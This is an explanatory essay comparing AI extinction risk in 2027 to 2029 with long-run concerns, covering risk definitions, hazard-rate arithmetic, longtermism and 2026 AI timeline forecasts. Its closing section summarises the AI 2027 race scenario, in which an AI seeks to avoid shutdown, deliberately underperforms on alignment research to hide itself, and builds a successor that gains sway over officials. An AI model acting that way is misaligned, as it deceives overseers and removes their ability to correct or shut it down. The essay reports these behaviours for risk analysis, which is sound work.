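# AI extinction risk in 2027 to 2029 compared with risk over the coming centuries

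## What is being compared: extinction risk in a few years and over centuries

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Some forecasters expect AI that outperforms human researchers as early as 2027, and some people who work on AI safety put the chance that advanced AI kills everyone at one in ten or higher. Others don't expect AI that capable, or extinction, for decades, if ever. A separate, longer-term concern is how good the coming centuries will be if humanity survives. Work on the two concerns competes, at least in part, for the same money, researchers and political attention.

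Is an AI catastrophe in roughly 2027 to 2029 more pressing than the quality of the long-run future? How does the answer depend on when powerful AI is expected? Forecasts of that date are wide. According to *Monday AI Radar 18*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Would surviving the next few decades make a long and good future likely, or only possible?

Much of the difficulty in comparing these risks is that most of what a catastrophe would destroy would have happened long after it struck. An AI catastrophe in 2028 would kill the people alive then and prevent all the later centuries of human life, and people disagree about how much those centuries should count.

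### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction means the death of all humans, with no descendants. The definition mentions descendants because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into another species, which would be no cause for concern in itself. The universe will eventually become unable to support life, so only premature extinction is worth preventing.

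Existential catastrophe is a wider notion than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), where a risk is existential if it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens. Extinction is the plainest case, but Greaves lists others: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level and never regaining advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that permanently controls the whole world, or climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

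The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. For this reason, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as horrible but endurable. The requirement of permanence makes catastrophes short of extinction hard to identify even after they begin. Greaves notes that someone speaking shortly after an AI-assisted takeover of the world could not know for certain whether the new regime would last forever or fall in a generation.

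Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and outlines how this could happen without an attack or a sudden jump in AI capability. In its scenario, companies and governments replace human workers with cheaper and better AI. Wages, which have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, shrink, along with the influence people now have as workers, customers and taxpayers. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, humans stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials,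 which could end in extinction.

An example shows why extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe need to be distinguished. Suppose AI systems run the companies, ministries and armies. People live on a public stipend, in housing no worse than today's, and raise children who do the same. Nothing they vote for, buy or refuse to do changes what the AI systems build or where the resources go, and no later generation regains control. Humanity is disempowered but not extinct. Under Bostrom's definition this is also an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost the ability to decide what to do with its future.

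Greaves also allows that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if humanity gave way to other beings, AI included, that were just as intelligent and sentient. Under a simpler convention, every extinction of humanity counts as an existential catastrophe, whatever comes after it.

An estimate of AI risk can change several times over depending on whether it refers to extinction or disempowerment. In the discussion below *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that the human species continues past 2100, if humanity has been disempowered, above 50% and perhaps at 80% or more. He also expects that people would feel fairly content in most such scenarios. If the chance of survival is 80%, a 10% chance of disempowerment by AI this century implies about a 2% chance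 of extinction by that route. Another participant, Tristan Katz, objected that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment, in which case most of the 10% would be extinction risk. So when someone puts "AI risk" at 10% without defining it, readers can't tell whether that is the chance that everyone dies.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

A risk percentage also needs a stated time period. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, such as a year, if none has happened before it. Cumulative risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens by a given date. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *h*)^*n*, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

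Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe over three years is 10%, spread evenly. The chance of survival is 0.9, and its cube root is about 0.9655, so the hazard rate is about 3.5% a year. This is slightly more than a third of 10% because the world faces the risk in the second and third years only if it survives until then. Now suppose instead that the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year. The cumulative risk is then 0.3% over three years and about 9.5% over a century, which is nearly the risk that the first case reaches in three years. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%.

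What happens after the dangerous years matters at least as much as the danger itself, as a few combinations show.

| Hazard rate | Risk over three years | Risk over a century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year throughout | 0.3% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 3.5% a year for three years, then 0.1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 3.5% a year for three years, then zero | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 3.5% a year throughout | 10% | 97% | practically nil |

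Someone who puts the risk at 10% by the end of 2029 could hold any of the last three positions. If the hazard rate afterwards is 0.1% a year, eliminating the near-term risk raises humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years only from 33% to 37%. If the hazard rate falls to zero, eliminating the near-term risk raises that chance from 90% to 100%. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through this period.

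The 0.1% annual risk is an illustration and may well be too high as a permanent rate. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, offer a rough ceiling for natural causes. Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries, during which nature has not changed much. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, then gives at most about a 1% chance of extinction in the next century, or 0.01% a year. There is no such record for risks that people create. Even so, the essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that a constant annual risk could be much lower than 0.1%, and that there may be a 5 or 10% chance of a development that secures humanity's long-term survival.

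### Where the question comes from

Much of this debate draws on an image from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan supposed that on many worlds life begins, intelligence evolves, and technology then brings the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) stressed that the same technology that first lets a species wipe itself out also lets it travel to other planets, and that both powers arrive within a few centuries of a 4.5-billion-year history. A visitor who arrived on Earth at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in that window. Sagan wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now".

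The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view for three decades. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, traces it from 1984, when Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history, to 2011, when he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and to a talk in 2015. In the talk, Parfit argued that the dangerous period is the one before people settle other planets, because after that a single disaster can no longer kill everyone. MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted the claim in his written work without arguing for it, and distinguishes two ways it might be true. Extinction risk might be unusually high now, or someone might soon invent a technology, most likely AI smarter than people, that lets those alive at the time keep their own values in force indefinitely. MacAskill grants that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually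 influential, but finds it quite unlikely to be the most influential time ever.

An early list by Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly in rough order of probability. It put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. In his example, a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom also explained that the probabilities in such lists are degrees of belief, based on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but it was still a risk given what people knew beforehand. Nobody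 can check estimates of existential risk against a record of past extinctions.

The best known of these estimates is from Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he restated the main components: 1 in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. AI accounts for more than half of the total. Ord left the AI figure roughly unchanged. New systems had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies had also started to race one another.

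Spread evenly over a hundred years, Ord's one in six comes to a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year. But the estimate doesn't require an even spread, and a reader who accepts it could place most of the danger in 2028 or in 2090. Ord warned that each component could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that his chapter deals mainly with an AI system that seizes control, but also mentions a slow slide into an AI-run future and deliberate misuse by people, and that he doesn't say whether his 1 in 10 for AI includes them.

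Similar-looking figures often measure different things. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) cites Ord's one in six alongside the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation collapses by 2100, and a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100 from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Rees's figure is three times Ord's, but the two do not contradict each other, because a civilisation can collapse and recover.

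### Longtermism, and fearing extinction without it

*'Longtermism'* (MacAskill 2019, revised 2021) defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that this is *the* key priority. The Global Priorities Institute's *What is longtermism?* refers to effects many thousands of years ahead, or more.

Hutchinson reports that many longtermists have shifted their focus from extinction towards other dangers, such as a small group of people using AI to gain extreme power, even though extinction is the one event whose effects clearly never wear off. In his reply to her, MacAskill gives one reason for the shift. He argues that AI that disempowered humanity would still settle space, so there is a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He puts the chance at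 over 50% that something before 2100 meaningfully changes how good that life's long-term future will be. In a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security, respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second. Only 16 self-selected people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of a wider trend.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that arguments about AI too often begin with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. If powerful AI may arrive within a few decades, a person under about 50 has a simpler reason to worry, because it might kill them and everyone they know. Alexander thinks longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the present rarely disagree in practice. To construct a case where they would, he imagines a choice between lifting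 a billion people out of poverty for certain and preventing a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all 10 billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted. Someone who counts only present people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war.

However, counting only present lives may not make preventing extinction the top priority. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* roughly estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives 20 times more cheaply than the best charities identified by the evaluator GiveWell. The next percentage point might cost over $100 billion, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. The weight given to future people therefore starts to matter once the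 cheap opportunities run out.

MacAskill, replying to Alexander, worried about what people would do if personal danger were their only reason to care about AI risk. Some would decide that they would gain enough from advanced AI, perhaps including a vastly longer life, to justify a small risk of misalignment, and would push for faster development. Others might lose interest if AI progress slowed over the following ten years and the near-term risk looked lower.

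## When powerful AI is expected

The chance of an AI catastrophe in 2027 to 2029 depends on how capable AI becomes in those years. An AI system that still needs people to direct its research and run its computers can hardly take control of the world from them. Forecasts published in 2026 of when AI will no longer need this help range from early 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

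### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose predicted dates are among the earliest, tracks progress through a series of milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone while still employing all its engineers. An Automated Coder can build any experiment someone describes, but it may be poor at choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers call research taste.

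A Superhuman AI Researcher also has that skill, and a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It could still be a mediocre lawyer or doctor. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

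Forecasts of different milestones can't be compared directly, because the milestones may be years apart and forecasters disagree about how many. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports median estimates of the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence: about one year for Daniel Kokotajlo and about two for his colleague Eli Lifland. Someone who predicts full automation of coding in 2028 may therefore hold the same view as someone who predicts superintelligence in 2030.

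People also use these terms loosely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) uses "superintelligence" for what the AI Futures Project would call a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can fully automate AI research. He points out that people who discuss "timelines" may also mean the date of some effect on the physical world, of a visible AI takeover, of everyone's death, or of the point of no return, the last moment when people could still prevent a catastrophe. The forecasts below are all about capabilities, and none gives the date of a catastrophe.

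### The AI Futures Project's dates, April 2025 to August 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. Many readers took the title as a prediction. In a note added that November, the forecasters explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

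The most likely year for powerful AI and the median year can be many years apart. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 10% to all earlier years together, and spread the remaining 70% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the chance of powerful AI arriving by the end of that year would be only 30%, so the median would fall years later.

By December 2025, when the AI Futures Project released a quantitative model, its forecast dates had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The main evidence was the time horizon reported by METR, an evaluation organisation. This is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how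 long they would take a skilled person. Newer models had continued a fast trend, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend, a threshold three times lower would be reached about 1.6 doublings sooner, or a little over six months if each doubling takes four months. So perhaps a third of his year-and-a-half shift came from revising how good he thought an Automated Coder has to be.

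By August the three forecasters had added two other methods, one using the speed-up of coding and one using AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
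| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These colleagues share a model and read the same evidence, but their medians are 26 months apart and the dates by which they are 90% confident are 40 years apart. Most of the difference comes from how likely they think it is that something unforeseen will slow progress. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% probability by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%.

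All the August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The November forecasts make much the same assumption. To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to adjust them for the chance of a slowdown. If a forecaster gives 60% to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a one in four chance of a slowdown that delays it past that year, the overall chance is 45%.

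### Extrapolating the speed-up of coding

The forecasters' favourite method in August relies on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures what AI adds. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and *T* the doubling time, the wait for an Automated Coder is *T* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

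Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average answer was 4. Lifland and colleagues estimated the doubling time from changes in the answers of Anthropic's staff. Over seven months the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. This gives a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for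 one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought the trend was slower. The group's full model has a median of 32 for the uplift from an Automated Coder, which he considered somewhat too high.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
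| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | early 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the level that an Automated Coder has to reach from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the wait. The doubling time matters much more, because the wait is directly proportional to it. The evidence for the doubling time consists mostly of staff at one company estimating their own productivity over less than a year.

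A survey by METR (2026) suggests a slower trend. Respondents judged that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. Subtracting one from each figure leaves gains of 0.3, 1 and 1.5, so the doubling time is about seven months in the first year and about 20 months in the second. At 20 months per doubling, an uplift of 20 would not come until 2033. The value of someone's work differs from their coding speed, which METR expects to change more. Even so, estimates of the same milestone based on two surveys of people who use AI at work can differ by five years.

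### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, forecasters got a different kind of evidence, from a METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

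The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

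The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only doubt about each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration is an artefact.

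It also matters whether progress has become faster or made a single jump. A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Scores from models that Anthropic had used internally but not released suggest a sustained faster rate, and including the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

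METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), shows that progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The boost from a new technique like this may fade, but if AI is speeding up AI research, each better model can help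 build the next one sooner.

Short forecasts therefore depend heavily on the 80% figure, which outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) confirms that the redacted material includes the grounds for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's judgment about its cause.

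METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

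### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra drew a stronger conclusion from the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made the human researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra argues that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. She also puts the factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share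 in it.

Better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, she suggests, the speed-up may now be about tenfold. A tenfold speed-up is more useful than a team ten times as large, because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside.

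Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, and leaving aside the point about easy ideas, equal weights imply a labour speed-up of about 6. The speed-up is 3.7 if labour has a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, and 21 if those weights are reversed. Replacing the starting figure of 2 with METR's 1.4 for all developers lowers the equal-weights speed-up to about 3.

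Direct evidence on researchers' speed is weak. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about twelvefold from their best internal model. This is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model Kwa tried. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Cotra's argument makes a large speed-up plausible, but the estimates range from about twofold to twelvefold.

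If the speed-up compounds, with better AI helping researchers build even better AI more quickly, Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The November 2026 forecasts

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its dates. All its forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

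Lifland and colleagues named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change. They inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Taking 80% of the 0.9 excess over the old rate gives 0.72, or a total of about 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
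| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each point on the capabilities index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which software progress feeds on itself | some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

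The methods give similar dates, but they rely on much of the same evidence. Most use METR's estimate, Anthropic's data on its own research, or Anthropic employees' opinions of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would shift together.

The February date deserves particular caution. The forecasters reached it by discarding simulated futures that did not match the new evidence, which left very few. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an acceleration by November 2026 had been under 4%. The date therefore depends on a small and unusual set of futures. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They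 warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz takes METR's findings seriously but doesn't accept these dates. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody tried to slow AI development. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

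### Why other forecasts are decades later

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a median forecast of 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but the AI Futures Project uses it to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

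The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, and they would be even later without that assumption. For example, an expert might give an 80% chance that it arrives this century and, if it does, a median date of 2050. That expert's overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only 40%.

The choice of milestone explains part of the gap. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to excel in only one field, while the panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. But the two groups also disagree about timing, because the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, and that milestone is about as broad as the panel's and requires a higher standard.

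Newer evidence also can't explain most of the gap. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment, and some members may now expect earlier dates. But in August, also before the assessment, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was already November 2027.

What happens once AI can do AI research matters more. In the forecasts with early dates, a Superhuman AI Researcher soon produces Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because it does in months what would have taken people years, and learning the rest of white-collar work is one more research problem. That step could take much longer if experiments need more computing power than companies have, or if AI can't learn some occupations without data that accumulate slowly. These forecasters acknowledge such obstacles. In August, Lifland guessed that accounting for the supply of data would make his dates a little later, and Halstead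 thought that weaknesses in AI's judgment and trustworthiness might hold back even an Automated Coder. Anyone who considers these obstacles severe can accept METR's figures and still expect AI to take decades to master every occupation.

The choice of respondents probably also affects the forecast dates. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join a timelines project or lead an AI safety organisation, so early dates from these groups partly reflect who belongs to them. The dates could still be right, but agreement within these groups is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no prior commitment.

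A forecaster with a late median can still be seriously concerned about the next three years. Ord's 80% range of 3 to 100 years, for instance, leaves a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives in under three years. The near-term risk depends on the probability that a forecaster gives to powerful AI arriving before 2030, which can't be worked out from a median of 2033 or 2050 alone.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

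Lifland and Kokotajlo have graded the early predictions they made in *AI 2027*. For each measurable prediction, they calculated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%.

The scenario's predictions were least accurate on some of the benchmarks. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on coding time horizons almost exactly matched the forecasters' central model, but was only 66% as fast as the curve they had originally published,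 which contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but struggle to find widespread use.

In the scenario, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, the forecasters estimated that it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

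This is a fairly good record for so specific a forecast, and the errors were mostly from expecting too much too soon. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how they averaged. The median of individual predictions, which they considered a worse method, is 84%. The February grades also cover only 2025, when AI did little of the research and progress mostly followed existing trends. They provide little evidence about whether progress will accelerate sharply once AI does most of the research, which is the part of the scenario that matters for extinction risk this decade.

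The forecasters have changed their minds quickly on this point. In February they judged that the speed-up of AI research was behind the scenario, largely because they had come to think their original estimate for early 2025 was too high. By November they thought AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either their August model left out something important or the 1.7-fold acceleration is an overestimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would help settle which.

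## From powerful AI to human extinction: the steps and how long they take

After a company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher, several more steps would have to happen before humans went extinct, and some of them involve mines, factories and ships rather than software. A forecast of AI extinction therefore involves three dates: when AI becomes powerful enough to cause it, when people lose their last chance to prevent it (the point of no return), and when people die.

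### Three dates that debates run together

Public arguments are usually about when people would die, rather than when extinction would become unavoidable. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that no one needs to worry about that scenario. But someone could agree with Marcus that people will still be alive in 2030 and also believe that by then they will be unable to avoid extinction. The popular shorthand p(doom) is also unclear about timing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it, without specifying a date, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include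 the collapse of civilisation.

The point of no return is the most important date for anyone trying to prevent extinction, because nothing done after it changes the outcome. Suppose one forecaster expects everyone to die in 2030 and another in 2045, but both place the point of no return at the end of 2027. By both forecasts, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate, starting in January 2027, would come a year too late. It would be in time for a third forecaster who expects everyone to die in 2030 but thinks people could switch the AI off until shortly before then.

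Unlike the deaths, the point of no return may pass without anyone noticing. It may also come gradually. For example, people's chance of regaining control could fall from 60% to 30% to 5% over a year as they rely on AI for more decisions, and observers could reasonably disagree about when it became too late.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The race ending of *AI 2027* gives a date for every step. By the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a Superhuman AI Researcher, Agent-4, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and reliably rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. It ends up driven to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for what people want. Agent-4 secretly does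 poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it.

OpenBrain's safety staff find evidence of this when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been doing badly on purpose. Someone leaks the staff's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

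Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. The AI Futures Project says this is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off if it tried. It doesn't need to take that risk, because the officials who would have to order a shutdown depend on its advice and are pleased with the results.

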